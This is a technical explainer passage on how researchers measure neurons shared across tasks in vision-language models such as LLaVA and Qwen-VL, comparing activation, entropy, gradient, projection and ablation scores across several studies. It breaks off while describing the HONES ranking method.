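# Neurons shared across tasks in multimodal models: how overlap is measured and whether it signals importance

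## What a shared neuron is and why its importance is disputed

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes images and text as input and produces text. One model can use the same weights to name the animal in a photograph, read a sign, write a caption and judge whether a given caption fits a picture. Researchers often rank the units in these models, called neurons, by how much each one matters for a task. Neurons that rank near the top for more than one task are shared neurons, and recent studies disagree about what ranking high on several tasks means.

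### The model and its neurons

Vision-language models typically have three parts, an arrangement that Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) call an "adapter" architecture in *Same Task, Different Circuits*. An image encoder turns the patches of a picture into a sequence of vectors, or lists of numbers. An adapter, which some models omit, projects those vectors into the space that the rest of the model uses for words. The language decoder then takes the vectors for the picture and the written prompt as one sequence and generates an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Qwen2-VL-7B's decoder started from the weights of a text-only language model, whereas Gemma 3's learned from both images and text from the beginning.

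Researchers usually look for shared neurons in the decoder. Huang, Huo and colleagues (2024) give two reasons in *MINER*. An image encoder processes only images, so its neurons can't be compared across kinds of input, and earlier research had found that images and text become aligned in meaning inside the language model rather than in the adapter.

The decoder is a transformer, a stack of layers with the same design. Each token has a vector that passes up through the stack, the residual stream, and every layer changes this vector only by adding to it. A layer makes two additions. Its attention heads bring in information from other tokens, and its feed-forward network then works on each token's vector separately. If $a$ is a token's vector after the attention step, the vector that leaves the layer is

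$$h = a + \sum_i z_i w_i$$

where the sum runs over the neurons of that layer's feed-forward network. Here $z_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$, a single number that the network computes afresh for each token, and $w_i$ is the neuron's output vector, which training has fixed. A feed-forward neuron is this unit together with its input weights, which determine the activation, and its output weights, which make up $w_i$. Its own contribution to the residual stream is

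$$\Delta r_i = z_i w_i$$

In the models that Nikankin and colleagues analyse, the activation is itself a product of two terms, $z_i = \sigma(g_i \cdot a)\,(u_i \cdot a)$, where $g_i$ and $u_i$ are the neuron's two sets of input weights and $\sigma$ is a fixed non-linear function. (These formulas leave out biases and a rescaling step called layer normalisation.)

A neuron therefore always adds a multiple of the same output vector. At an activation of 3 it adds three times that vector, near 0 it adds almost nothing, and at a negative activation it adds a vector pointing the opposite way. After the last layer, the decoder compares the finished vector with a stored vector for every token in its vocabulary, and the closest matches become the most probable next tokens. A neuron whose output vector is close to the stored vector for "cat" makes "cat" more probable when its activation is high. Many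 neurons affect the prediction less directly, because later layers take what they add as input.

Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, count 352,256 neurons in LLaVA-1.5-7B, a widely studied open model with 32 layers of 11,008 neurons each. The idea that a single neuron could have an identifiable function came from work on simpler networks. Dang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Explainable and Interpretable Multimodal Large Language Models*, trace part of this idea to "knowledge neurons" in text-only transformers. When researchers switched these neurons off, the model became much less accurate on the corresponding facts.

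### Four tasks on one picture

Tasks are easier to compare fairly when they use the same pictures. In *From Heads to Neurons*, Wang, Hu and Jiang (2026) collected 12,000 photographs from COCO, a public image collection, that people had already annotated for four tasks. They give the model each photograph four times, with a different instruction for each task.

| Task | Instruction | Target for the cat picture | Readout |
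|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | Say what kind of animal this is | cat | A short answer |
| Reading text | Transcribe the lettering in the marked box | MERRELL, the lettering in the picture | A string of characters |
| Captioning | Describe the image in one sentence | A sentence about a cat on a shoe | Free text |
| Image-to-text retrieval | Say whether a candidate caption is correct | Yes for the cat caption, No for one about a dog | The probability of "Yes" |

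The readout is the form in which the researchers collect the model's answer to a task. In retrieval, each picture has 50 candidate captions, one of them correct, and the model sees them one at a time. The researchers then rank the captions by the probability the model gives to the word "Yes".

With this design, all tasks use the same pictures, except that in the reading task a blue box marks the text to transcribe. A difference between two lists of important neurons therefore cannot come from one task having street scenes and the other documents. But the tasks still require different outputs, and it is not obvious how to compare the importance of a neuron that helps produce the single word "Yes" with that of a neuron that helps build a sentence.

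### From four rankings to shared neurons

Researchers first give each neuron an importance score for each task. Some scores measure how active the neuron is, while others measure how much it contributes to the right answer. Researchers then rank all the neurons by score and keep the highest-scoring ones as the task-critical set. Wang and colleagues keep the top 1%, which is about 3,500 neurons per task in LLaVA-1.5-7B.

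Four tasks give four such sets, which overlap. Every neuron in at least one set belongs to exactly one of 15 groups: four for neurons in a single set, six for pairs of tasks, four for triples, and one for neurons in all four sets. A neuron is task-specific if it appears in exactly one set and shared if it appears in two or more.

Whether a neuron is labelled shared or task-specific depends on which tasks researchers compare, how they score neurons and what cutoff they choose. Suppose that a neuron in LLaVA ranks 900th out of 352,256 for question answering, 2,000th for retrieval, 5,000th for reading text and 40,000th for captioning. With a cutoff of 1%, it is shared between question answering and retrieval. Its rank for reading text is still very high but falls outside the cutoff, and a cutoff of 2% would make the neuron shared among three tasks. A task-specific neuron can also become a shared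 one when researchers add a fifth task to the comparison, without any change in the model.

The usual measure of overlap between two whole sets of neurons is intersection over union (IoU), the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in at least one. If two sets of 3,500 neurons share 500, their union holds 6,500 and the IoU is 7.7%.

### Two other meanings of "shared"

Sharing across tasks happens inside one model. Researchers also use the word "shared" when studying two other questions, and a neuron can be shared in one sense but not in another.

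Some researchers ask whether a neuron serves more than one modality, or kind of input. Xu and colleagues show a neuron in LLaVA that is highly active both on image patches that contain doughnuts and on the pieces of the word "doughnut" in the accompanying text. They call it a multi-modal neuron, whereas visual neurons and text neurons are active mainly on one kind of token. The survey by Dang and colleagues describes similar neurons in CLIP, an older model that matches images with text. These neurons are active for a concept both when a picture shows the thing itself and when it shows the written word. Huang and colleagues look for modality-specific neurons, which matter for images or for text in particular.

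None of this shows whether a neuron is shared across tasks. Xu and colleagues found the doughnut neuron using image descriptions alone, so it could be important only for captioning. Conversely, all four tasks on the cat picture involve both an image and a written instruction, so a neuron in all four task-critical sets could be a pure text neuron that helps with following instructions.

Nikankin and colleagues also compare modalities, but they pose the same problem as an image and as text, e.g. counting bananas in a picture and counting the word "banana" in a list. They then ask whether the model uses the same components for both.

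Other researchers compare neurons between models. In *Do LLMs and VLMs Share Neurons for Inference?*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compare a text-only mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with a vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The two models' decoders correspond unit by unit, so the researchers can check whether the unit at a given position matters for multi-step problems in both. They define a neuron more broadly than usual, as any row or column of a weight matrix, including the matrices used in attention, so their counts are not comparable with counts of feed-forward neurons. Older work, which Dang and colleagues review, found "Rosetta neurons" that detect similar features in different vision networks and "universal neurons" that behave consistently across separate instances of GPT-2, an early language model. These findings concern what different models have in common and do not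 establish whether any one model uses the same neuron for captioning and for reading.

### Ablation, circuits and polysemantic neurons

A high score only estimates a neuron's importance. Researchers usually check the estimate by ablation, which means suppressing or replacing the activations of chosen neurons and measuring how much worse the model does. Wang and colleagues suppress the activations. An alternative is to replace them with the activations the same neurons had on a slightly altered problem with a different answer, such as 86 + 16 in place of 86 + 15. Researchers often report the result as a relative performance drop, so a fall in accuracy from 60% to 45% counts as a 25% drop.

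A circuit is a subset of a model's components, or of the connections between them, that reproduces the model's behaviour on a task. Researchers test a circuit by ablating everything outside it and measuring faithfulness, the share of the full model's performance that remains, on a scale where 0 corresponds to ablating every component and 1 to the intact model. Faithfulness tests whether a circuit is sufficient for the task, whereas ablating a group of neurons tests whether they are necessary. A circuit can be sufficient without being necessary, for example when the model has a second set of neurons that does the same work.

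A neuron is polysemantic if it serves several unrelated functions. Cui and colleagues note that many neurons are not tied to a single concept, and this makes shared neurons hard to interpret. For example, a neuron might help produce brand names when the model reads text and help start sentences when it writes captions. It would rank high for both tasks even though they have no step in common. Wang and colleagues raise a related concern that the scores themselves may be too high for neurons that take part in several of the model's internal pathways.

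### Three views

Wang and colleagues conclude that shared neurons matter most, especially those shared between question answering and other tasks. *Sharing Matters* (2024), an earlier study of text-only models, reached a similar conclusion about neurons shared across languages and tasks.

A different view is that overlap shows which tasks are related, while specialised neurons contribute most to performing them. Its main support comes from *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026).

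The third view, which draws on work by Nikankin and colleagues, is that neuron overlap is a poor measure of shared function because different neurons can perform the same function.

These views come from different comparisons. Wang and colleagues studied four image tasks in two models of about seven billion parameters. Han and colleagues gave 46 text-only tasks to six language models with 24 to 123 billion parameters, and kept only the top 0.1% of neurons for each task. Nikankin and colleagues compared picture and text versions of five tasks in three vision-language models. Their circuits include attention heads as well as neurons, and they count the same neuron at two positions in the prompt as two separate components. Two circuits can therefore use the same neuron without overlapping there, except in the part that handles the picture or its text equivalent, where the researchers ignore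 position.

The papers also define specialised neurons differently. Han and colleagues sort their tasks into four domains (language, formal reasoning, social reasoning and physical reasoning) and call a neuron "shared" only if it matters in two or more of them. They would therefore class a neuron that ranks high for two kinds of arithmetic as specialised, although it is shared under Wang and colleagues' definition. The claims that shared neurons matter most and that specialised neurons contribute most could both be true of the same neurons if question answering and retrieval turned out to belong to one domain.

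The disagreement about function is harder to settle by defining terms. Wang and colleagues and Han and colleagues both treat overlap as a sign that two tasks rely on the same mechanism. But a polysemantic neuron can be shared by two tasks while doing something different in each, and redundancy can let two tasks perform the same function with different neurons. How often either happens in a real model has to be measured, and the answer affects practical choices. Someone who wants to improve a model's captions by adjusting a few hundred neurons has to choose between adjusting shared neurons, which could disturb its answers to questions, and adjusting task-specific ones, which may have little effect on the captions.

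## How neurons are labelled task-specific, modality-specific or shared

Every label depends on a score and a cutoff, whether researchers compare tasks, kinds of picture or modalities. The cutoff can be a share of all neurons, such as the top 1%, or a value that the score must exceed. A fixed share always selects the same number of neurons, even if none stands out.

### Scores based on activations

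Activation frequency is the share of tokens on which a neuron is active, which usually means that its activation is above zero. For neuron $i$ and task $t$,

$$f_i(t) = \frac{1}{N_t}\sum_{n=1}^{N_t}\mathbf{1}[z_{i,n}>0]$$

where $N_t$ is the number of tokens in the task's data, $z_{i,n}$ is the neuron's activation on token $n$, and the bracket counts as 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Frequency is cheap, because one run of the model per example provides the score for every neuron and nobody needs to know the right answers. It shows how widely a neuron responds. It doesn't show how strongly, since an activation of 0.01 counts as much as one of 10.

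Researchers also count active neurons in different ways. Zhao, Choenni and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Culture-Sensitive Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, record only the first of the two factors that make up an activation, $\sigma(g_i \cdot a)$. A neuron counts as active when this factor is positive, even if the second factor makes the activation negative. Wang and colleagues' version of the score counts examples instead of tokens, and a neuron is active on an example if its activation is above zero on at least one token. A picture alone takes up hundreds of tokens in LLaVA, so many neurons probably score close to 100%, which makes them hard to rank.

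Mean activation measures strength:

$$m_i(t) = \frac{1}{N_t}\sum_{n=1}^{N_t}|z_{i,n}|$$

Some researchers leave out the absolute value or use the maximum instead of the mean. These scores all omit the neuron's output vector, so a highly activated neuron with a short output vector may add less to the residual stream than a modestly activated one with a long output vector. Mean activation also can't distinguish a neuron that makes the right answer more likely from one that makes it less likely.

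Entropy measures how evenly a neuron's activity is spread over several tasks or domains. Researchers divide each frequency by the sum of the neuron's frequencies, which gives shares $p_i(t) = f_i(t)/\sum_s f_i(s)$, and then compute

$$H_i = -\sum_t p_i(t)\log p_i(t)$$

With five domains, $H_i$ is 0 for a neuron active in only one of them and $\log 5 \approx 1.61$ for a neuron equally active in all five. Researchers look for domain-specific neurons among those with low scores. Unlike frequency and mean activation, this score compares domains directly, but the division removes information about how active the neuron is overall. A neuron active on 90% of tokens in every domain scores 1.61, and so does one active on 1% in every domain. A neuron active on a handful of medical tokens and never elsewhere scores 0, the same as one active on most medical tokens and never elsewhere. Zhao and colleagues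 guard against this by first removing neurons that are not frequently active in any of the groups they compare.

On/off entropy, $-f_i\log f_i-(1-f_i)\log(1-f_i)$, is a different score with a similar name. Here $f_i$ is the fraction of a single task's examples on which neuron $i$ is active, and the score is highest when that fraction is one half. It doesn't measure whether a neuron is more active on one task than on another.

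### Scores based on the answer

Gradient attribution estimates how much the answer depends on a neuron. A common form multiplies the activation by the gradient of the answer's log-probability:

$$A_i = z_i\,\frac{\partial \log P(y\mid x)}{\partial z_i}$$

Here $P(y\mid x)$ is the probability the model gives the correct answer $y$ for input $x$. The product approximates how far the log-probability would fall if the activation were zero, assuming that the log-probability changes linearly with the activation. It includes effects that reach the answer through later layers. When the probability is already close to 1, small changes in an activation barely affect it, so the score can be close to zero even for a neuron whose complete removal would change the answer. Integrated gradients, a variant that takes more computation, reduce this problem by averaging the gradient over several points between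 zero and the actual activation.

Computing gradients also requires a target that changes smoothly, such as the probability of "cat". Accuracy does not change smoothly, and neither does BLEU-4, a caption metric based on matching sequences of up to four words.

Projection onto output tokens measures what a neuron contributes to one particular word. If $e_v$ is the stored vector for token $v$, the contribution is

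$$c_i(v) = (z_i w_i)\cdot e_v$$

For example, if we again ignore layer normalisation, a neuron with an activation of 3 and an output vector for which $w_i \cdot e_{\text{cat}} = 0.2$ adds 0.6 to the logit of "cat", the raw score that the model later converts into a probability. The sign shows whether the neuron promotes or suppresses the word. However, projection measures only the neuron's direct effect on the output. A neuron in an early layer might respond to fur and add a vector that affects the logit of "cat" only through later layers. Its projection would be near zero even if the answer depended on that neuron.

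Projection also requires a target word, which is a problem for captions. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) object in *Attribution and Application of Multiple Neurons in Multimodal Large Language Models* that earlier methods could find neurons only for single tokens and relied on the model's vocabulary. HONES, the score used in the four-task comparison on COCO photographs, combines projection with interventions on attention heads.

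Ablation measures an effect directly instead of estimating it. For a set of neurons $S$ and a task $t$, the score is the average fall in the task's metric:

$$\Delta_t(S) = \mathbb{E}\left[M_t(x,y)-M_t^{S}(x,y)\right]$$

$M_t$ is the result with the intact model, and $M_t^{S}$ is the result with the neurons in $S$ suppressed. Any metric works, including accuracy and BLEU-4. Patching, a variant that replaces activations instead of suppressing them, uses the same formula.

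The main obstacle is compute. Testing LLaVA's 352,256 neurons one at a time on 7,000 examples would take about 2.5 billion runs of the model for each task, so researchers patch neurons in groups, or rank them with a score that takes less compute and use ablation only to check the result. Wang and colleagues found that patching LLaVA's neurons took 82.4 seconds per example even in groups, compared with 46.5 seconds for QRNCA, a gradient-based method.

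Ablation can also miss important neurons that are redundant, since two neurons with the same function may both score zero. The result depends on the value that replaces a neuron's activation, too. Huang and colleagues found that fixing their selected neurons at a slightly negative activation lowered performance, while doing the same to random neurons had no effect.

### A neuron that is active on nearly every input

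Suppose a neuron in LLaVA is active on 98% of tokens in question answering, 97% in reading text, 99% in captioning and 98% in retrieval. Few other neurons are active as often, and its activation is almost always close to 0.05.

By frequency, this neuron is in the top 1% for all four tasks, so it is labelled shared. If researchers treat the tasks as domains, each has a share of about 0.25, and the entropy is 1.386, which to three decimals is the maximum for four tasks. Researchers who label only the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy would leave this one unlabelled, although its activity is spread almost evenly across the tasks.

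Ablation may show that the neuron is unimportant. The neuron adds roughly $0.05\,w_i$ to every token's vector, whatever the image, so removing it shifts all these vectors by the same small amount. If the shift doesn't change the model's top answer, the neuron's score is zero on all four tasks.

The result could be different if the activation were steady at 20. The later layers would have adjusted to this large constant contribution during training, so setting the activation to zero might damage every task. Replacing it with its average of 20 would change almost nothing, because the neuron carries hardly any information about the particular picture. The neuron could therefore appear important for every task or for none, depending on the replacement value used in the ablation.

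### Labels for domains, modalities and cultures

Huo, Yan and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt, in *MMNeuron*, to label neurons in vision-language models by the kind of picture they respond to. They used an entropy score from research on language-specific neurons in text-only models. They gave the open models LLaVA-NeXT and InstructBLIP questions about everyday scenes, medical images, documents, driving scenes and remote-sensing images, which show the ground from above. They kept the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy in each of the image encoder, the adapter and the decoder, then assigned each neuron to every domain in which it activated more often than a set threshold.

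These "domain-specific" neurons can belong to several domains. The counts for LLaVA-NeXT's decoder range from 423 neurons for documents to 2,120 for remote sensing and add up to 5,677. But 1% of the decoder's 352,256 neurons is about 3,500, so some neurons must be counted in more than one domain.

Deactivating a domain's neurons usually had a small effect on questions from that domain. Deactivating these neurons in all three parts of LLaVA-NeXT lowered accuracy from 42.5% to 38.5% on remote sensing and from 74.9% to 73.5% on everyday scenes, but barely changed it on medical images. InstructBLIP's accuracy on medical images rose from 28.1% to 30.9%.

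LLaVA-NeXT's score on driving questions rose from 20.6 to 24.2 when Huo and colleagues deactivated its driving neurons, but this is weak evidence that those neurons were lowering the score. The score rose by the same amount when the researchers deactivated only the 13 driving neurons in the adapter, although the model's final hidden states changed by 0.0%. The rise therefore probably came from the evaluation.

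Huo and colleagues conclude that both models fail to make full use of domain-specific information. They note that deactivating these neurons changed LLaVA-NeXT's final hidden states by 17% to 50%, depending on the domain, but had little effect on accuracy. A simpler possible explanation is that low entropy identifies neurons that respond selectively, whether or not the correct answer depends on them.

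Later in 2024, Huang and colleagues developed MINER to find modality-specific neurons. A question about a picture contains both image and text tokens, so they scored each neuron separately on each kind of token. They treated special tokens, such as separators, as another kind. Attention mixes information between the kinds, but they found that most of it stayed within each kind, and MINER treats the kinds as separate.

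MINER scores each neuron by combining five measures: how often it activates, its mean activation, its maximum activation and two attention-weighted averages. It then selects about 2% of the neurons, because masking 1% did little and masking 5% nearly destroyed performance. The selection follows one of four rules, which differ in whether every layer or every modality must contribute equally. A neuron can be selected for more than one modality, so some of MINER's "modality-specific" neurons may matter for both images and text.

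Masking the selected neurons lowered Qwen2-VL's average score on four benchmarks from 0.56 to between 0.24 and 0.51, depending on the datasets used to find those neurons. Masking random neurons had almost no effect. Oddly, the score on TextVQA, a set of questions about text in pictures, fell from 0.90 to 0.75 when the masked neurons had been found with TextVQA itself, but to 0.38 when they had been found with questions about videos.

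These results are good evidence that the selected neurons matter, but much weaker evidence that they matter for a particular modality, because the main tests masked the neurons of all modalities together. In a smaller test on captions, the researchers masked neurons for one, two or three kinds of token, and performance fell further with each kind they added. But captioning requires both an image and text, so this test doesn't show that the image neurons are less important for a text-only task.

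MINER's own comparisons were early evidence that activation frequency may be a poor way to identify important neurons. Masking neurons selected by frequency alone gave a score of 0.88 or 0.89, compared with 0.89 or 0.90 for random neurons. Selecting by maximum activation alone lowered the score to 0.66 under the most effective selection rule.

Xu and colleagues sorted the neurons of LLaVA-1.5-7B differently, into visual, text, multi-modal and unknown. For each neuron, they took the 50 examples with the highest activations from 23,000 pictures with descriptions. An example counts as visual if more than four image tokens have an activation above 2, and as text if more than two text tokens have an activation above 3. It counts as multi-modal if both conditions hold and as unknown if neither does. The neuron's probability of belonging to each type is the proportion of its 50 examples that are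 of that type.

Most neurons don't fit clearly into any type. About 69% have no type with a probability above 80%. The others exceed that level for visual (5.4% of all neurons), text (14.2%), multi-modal (5.5%) or unknown (5.7%). Repeating the analysis on InternVL 2.5, a newer model, gave almost the same proportion. If every neuron is given its most probable type, one with probabilities of 40% visual, 30% multi-modal, 20% unknown and 10% text is labelled visual. The 50 examples are also only 0.2% of the data, so the label describes a neuron's extremes rather than its usual activity.

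Xu and colleagues tested only the unknown neurons by ablation. Removing the clearest cases, 3.2% of all neurons, lowered accuracy on questions about pictures from 65.6% to 64.1%, while removing the same number of random neurons lowered it to 62.9%. With 14.6% of neurons removed, accuracy fell to 58.9% for unknown neurons and 54.3% for random ones. Neurons with weak responses are therefore less important than average but still contribute to accuracy. The study did not test whether visual neurons matter more than text neurons for visual tasks.

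Zhao and colleagues used a stronger test of specificity in their work on culture-sensitive neurons. They gave the model multiple-choice questions about pictures from 25 cultures, which the dataset defines mostly by pairing a country with a language, such as Ireland and Irish. All questions were in English, so that neurons responding to a language would not be mistaken for neurons responding to a culture. The researchers recorded activations on about half of the questions, using only those the model answered correctly, and kept the top 1% of neurons for each culture. They then masked each culture's neurons and measured accuracy on the other half of the questions, for that culture and for the rest.

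They compared four scores, all based on activation frequency:

- the frequency for the culture itself
- entropy across cultures
- the absolute difference between the frequency for the culture and the neuron's average over all cultures
- ConAct, their own score, which is the neuron's highest frequency for any culture minus its second highest

The absolute difference can also select a neuron because it is unusually inactive for a culture. ConAct assigns each neuron only to the culture where its frequency is highest, whereas the other three can assign a neuron to several cultures.

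| Score used to choose neurons in Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Change in accuracy on the same culture (points) | Average change on other cultures (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | +0.96 | +1.07 |
| Entropy | +0.56 | +0.61 |
| Difference from average | −4.64 | −1.31 |
| ConAct | −5.52 | −0.64 |

Masking random neurons lowered accuracy by 0.19 points. Selecting neurons by frequency did not identify culture-specific ones, because masking the selected neurons had nearly the same effect for every culture. It changed the model's answer on about 17% of questions, but the gains and losses in accuracy roughly cancelled out.

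ConAct gave similar results on Pangea-7B, where scores fell 4.33 points on the same culture and 0.72 on the others. On LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B, they fell only 1.39 and 0.63 points. The evidence for culture-sensitive neurons is therefore fairly good in two models and weak in the third. Some cultures have only about 100 test questions, so the averages are more reliable than the results for any single culture.

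### How the scores compare on question answering

Wang and colleagues tested several families of score by masking the top 1% of neurons according to each score and measuring the relative drop in question-answering performance.

| Score | Drop in LLaVA-1.5-7B (%) | Drop in Qwen2.5-VL-7B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random neurons | 0.85 | 2.45 |
| On/off entropy | 3.20 | −2.36 |
| Mean activation | 6.82 | 22.05 |
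| Projection onto output tokens | 7.40 | 9.80 |
| Activation frequency | 11.33 | 5.00 |
| Change in the answer's probability | 16.50 | 19.40 |
| Patching in groups | 18.00 | 20.05 |
| Gradient attribution (QRNCA) | 20.80 | 24.50 |

HONES produced larger drops than any of these. Of the rest, gradient attribution was the best in both models. Patching also did well, which is not surprising because the test is itself an ablation. The activation scores were inconsistent. Frequency beat mean activation in LLaVA, but in Qwen mean activation was more than four times as effective as frequency and slightly better than patching. High activation is sometimes a good guide to importance, but we can't predict from these results which models that will be true for.

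The paper attributes frequency, mean activation and entropy to MINER, Xu and colleagues and *MMNeuron*, but its versions are simplified. MINER combines five scores, and Xu and colleagues count highly active tokens in a neuron's top examples. The difference is greatest for *MMNeuron*, which selects neurons with low entropy across domains, whereas the paper's comparison selects neurons with high on/off entropy on one task. A neuron active on half of the examples in every task would rank near the top in the comparison and near the bottom in *MMNeuron*. The finding that masking neurons selected by entropy improved Qwen's accuracy is therefore not evidence against *MMNeuron*'s score.

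Wang and colleagues also report the three activation scores for the other tasks, but for reading text, both models show the same drops to two decimals (10.40, 15.50 and −1.87). This may be a copying error, so question answering is the safer basis for comparison.

### The fifteen groups

With four task-critical sets, a neuron can be in or out of each one, which gives $2^4 = 16$ combinations. Excluding the combination in which a neuron is in none of the sets leaves 15 groups.

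| Number of sets | Groups |
|---|---|
| One (4 groups) | Question answering only; reading only; captioning only; retrieval only |
| Two (6 groups) | Question answering and reading; question answering and captioning; question answering and retrieval; reading and captioning; reading and retrieval; captioning and retrieval |
| Three (4 groups) | All except retrieval; all except captioning; all except reading; all except question answering |
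| Four (1 group) | All four tasks |

If $N_t$ is the task-critical set for task $t$, the group for a combination of tasks $A$ is

$$G_A = \bigcap_{t\in A} N_t \;\setminus\; \bigcup_{t\notin A} N_t$$

The group for $A$ contains the neurons that are in the set of every task in $A$ and in no other set. No neuron is therefore in more than one group, and the group for a pair of tasks is usually smaller than the overlap between their sets. Suppose the sets for question answering and retrieval share 500 neurons. Of these, 120 are also in the reading set and 60 in the captioning set, including 20 that are in both. The group for all four tasks then has 20 neurons, the group for the pair plus reading has 100, the group for the pair plus captioning has 40, and the group for the pair alone has the remaining 340.

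In both models that Wang and colleagues studied, most task-critical neurons belong to a single task. The shared ones are concentrated in a few groups that include question answering.

Under this formula, adding a fifth task can make a task-specific neuron shared. The captioning-only group excludes every neuron that is in another set, so if the four original sets stay the same, a new task can only remove neurons from this group.

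When a task is added, the number of neurons that change label depends on how similar it is to the existing tasks. A second captioning task would probably turn many captioning-specific neurons into shared ones, while a text-only arithmetic task might affect few. Splitting a task can also turn specific neurons into shared ones. Wang and colleagues note that their question-answering task covers counting, spatial reasoning and common sense, which may rely on different neurons. If these were three separate tasks, a neuron now labelled specific to question answering could be labelled as shared between counting and spatial reasoning.

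Merging categories has the opposite effect. Zhao and colleagues sometimes pool the six sets of questions from India into one culture. Suppose a neuron is active on 30% of tokens for the Hindi set, 28% for each of the other five Indian sets and 5% for every other culture. Its ConAct score is only 2 points when the sets are separate, so it probably misses the cutoff. Pooling the Indian sets raises the score to about 23 points, and the neuron could then rank among the most specific for India.

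## Putting rankings from different tasks on one scale

Researchers can compare two task-critical sets fairly only if the rankings behind them measure the same thing, which is hard to arrange when the tasks have different readouts. Activation scores work for any task because they ignore the answer, but ignoring it means they can miss the neurons that matter. Scores based on the answer do better, but researchers must first decide what counts as the answer when the model produces a string of letters or a whole sentence. Wang and colleagues designed HONES (Head-Oriented Neuron Explanation and Steering) to use the answer while treating all four tasks on the COCO photographs alike.

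### Answers of different lengths

Gradient attribution and projection are simplest when the answer is a single token. For the cat picture, the target is "cat" in question answering and "Yes" in retrieval. For reading the lettering, the target is "MERRELL", which the model probably produces as several tokens. A caption has about a dozen tokens, and other wordings can also be correct. For example, "A kitten sits on a sneaker" describes the picture but shares few tokens with the annotator's sentence.

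Researchers can score a neuron on each token of a caption and combine the scores, but the rule for combining them affects the ranking. Suppose that in a 12-token caption, one neuron adds 0.6 to the logit of "cat" where that is the correct next token, and adds nothing elsewhere. Another adds 0.1 to the logit of the correct token at all 12 positions, perhaps because it helps with grammar. Averaging over the caption gives 0.05 for the cat neuron and 0.1 for the grammar neuron, while taking the maximum gives 0.6 and 0.1. If the cat neuron ranks high for question answering, the choice of rule could determine whether it counts as shared with captioning.

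Wang and colleagues avoid this choice by testing gradient attribution, patching and similar methods only on question answering. On the other three tasks, they compare HONES only with activation scores and altered versions of HONES.

Activation scores have a different weakness when the tasks use the same pictures. Both models' prompts put the picture before the instruction, and the decoder processes each token using only that token and earlier ones. The activations on the image tokens are therefore the same whether the model is asked to answer a question, write a caption or judge a caption. The reading task is an exception because its blue box changes the picture. Image tokens usually far outnumber the words in these prompts, so a frequency or mean over all tokens will rank neurons similarly for the other three tasks even if the model processes the tasks differently. Wang and colleagues' versions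 of these scores use each neuron's highest activation on an example, which is also the same for the three tasks whenever it falls on an image token.

### What a 20% drop means

Ablation works with any metric, but the four tasks have metrics that behave differently.

| Task | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering | VQA accuracy | Agreement with the answers of ten people, with partial credit |
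| Reading text | ANLS (average normalised Levenshtein similarity) | How few letters someone would have to change to correct the answer |
| Captioning | BLEU-4 | Sequences of one to four words that also occur in five reference captions |
| Retrieval | NDCG@5 (normalised discounted cumulative gain) | How near the top the correct caption is, if it is in the first five |

ANLS divides the number of edits by the length of the longer string and subtracts the result from 1. "MERREL" needs one edit to become "MERRELL", so it scores $1 - 1/7 = 0.86$. The score is set to 0 if the similarity is below one half. "MERCK" needs four edits, so its similarity is 0.43 and it scores 0.

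In retrieval, only one of the 50 captions is correct, so NDCG@5 depends only on that caption's position $k$. The score is $1/\log_2(k+1)$ for the first five positions and 0 for the rest. First place scores 1, second place 0.63 and fifth place 0.39.

These metrics have different floors and practical ceilings. Putting the 50 captions in random order would give an average NDCG@5 of about 0.06. The floor is higher in question answering because a model that can't see the picture can still get many yes/no questions right. A retrieval score close to 1 is realistic, but a BLEU-4 score close to 1 would require the model to reproduce the annotators' wording almost exactly.

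The absolute size of a 20% relative drop depends on the starting score. Without ablation, LLaVA-1.5-7B scores 0.1285 on captioning and 0.9328 on retrieval. A 20% drop would lower the captioning score by 0.026, to 0.103, and the retrieval score by 0.187, to 0.746.

In retrieval, a loss of 0.187 would be a serious failure. It could mean that the correct caption dropped from first to second place for half of the pictures, or that it fell out of the top five for 19% of them.

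The drop in captioning score is harder to interpret. BLEU-4 is the fourth root of the product of four precisions, for matching sequences of one, two, three and four words, multiplied by a penalty for captions that are too short. A 20% drop could mean that all four precisions fell by 20%, or that the four-word precision fell by 59% and the others stayed the same, since $0.41^{1/4} \approx 0.8$. In the second case, the captions might still name the right objects but in less conventional phrases. The length penalty alone would also produce a 20% drop if the captions became about 18% shorter than the references.

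An alternative is to divide the drop by the distance between the intact score and the floor. Suppose the floor for question answering is 0.40, the score a model would get without access to the pictures. A fall from 0.652 to 0.474 is then 27% of the intact score, but 71% of what the model gains from seeing the picture. This method requires an estimate of the floor for each task, and Wang and colleagues report ordinary relative drops instead.

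### How HONES ranks neurons

The researchers split the 12,000 COCO images into 7,000 for finding important neurons, 2,000 for tuning their settings and 3,000 for testing the results. Because the images had to suit all four tasks, every one contains text, so captioning them may involve more reading than captioning ordinary photographs does.

The Yes/No format gives retrieval a one-token target, but some neurons could then matter only because they help with that format. When searching for neurons, the researchers use 2,000 of the 7,000 images as queries. For each query, they choose the 49 wrong captions closest in meaning from the 25,000 captions of the other 5,000 images, so the model can't succeed by rejecting obviously unrelated sentences. The other tasks use all 7,000 images, according to the paper's table of splits, so the rankings share a pool of pictures but retrieval uses only part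 of it.

HONES then ranks neurons in four steps.

**Finding the important heads.** Attention heads carry information from the picture and the instruction to the position where the model will answer. The procedure for ranking them comes from an earlier method by the same researchers. Wang, Hu and Jiang (2025), in *V-SEAM*, remove the contribution of a head by replacing its output with the average output of the other heads in its layer:

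$$\tilde{A}_h = \frac{1}{H-1}\sum_{h'\neq h} A_{h'}$$

Here $A_h$ is the output of head $h$ and $H$ is the number of heads in the layer. This is meant to keep the layer's overall structure while removing what is particular to one head. The earlier method measures a head's importance by the resulting fall in the probability of a single-token answer, which would not work for captions. HONES instead uses the fall in the task's own metric.

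The researchers keep 30 of LLaVA's 1,024 heads for each task, and 25 of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's. They chose these numbers by masking more and more of the top-ranked heads. Performance fell quickly at first, then levelled off at 26 to 30 masked heads in LLaVA and 23 to 25 in Qwen, depending on the task.

**Turning the answer into a vector.** For the answer "cat", the target vector $u$ is the decoder's stored vector for "cat". For a caption, HONES combines the stored vectors of many tokens and gives more weight to rare ones. The weight is a version of inverse document frequency (IDF):

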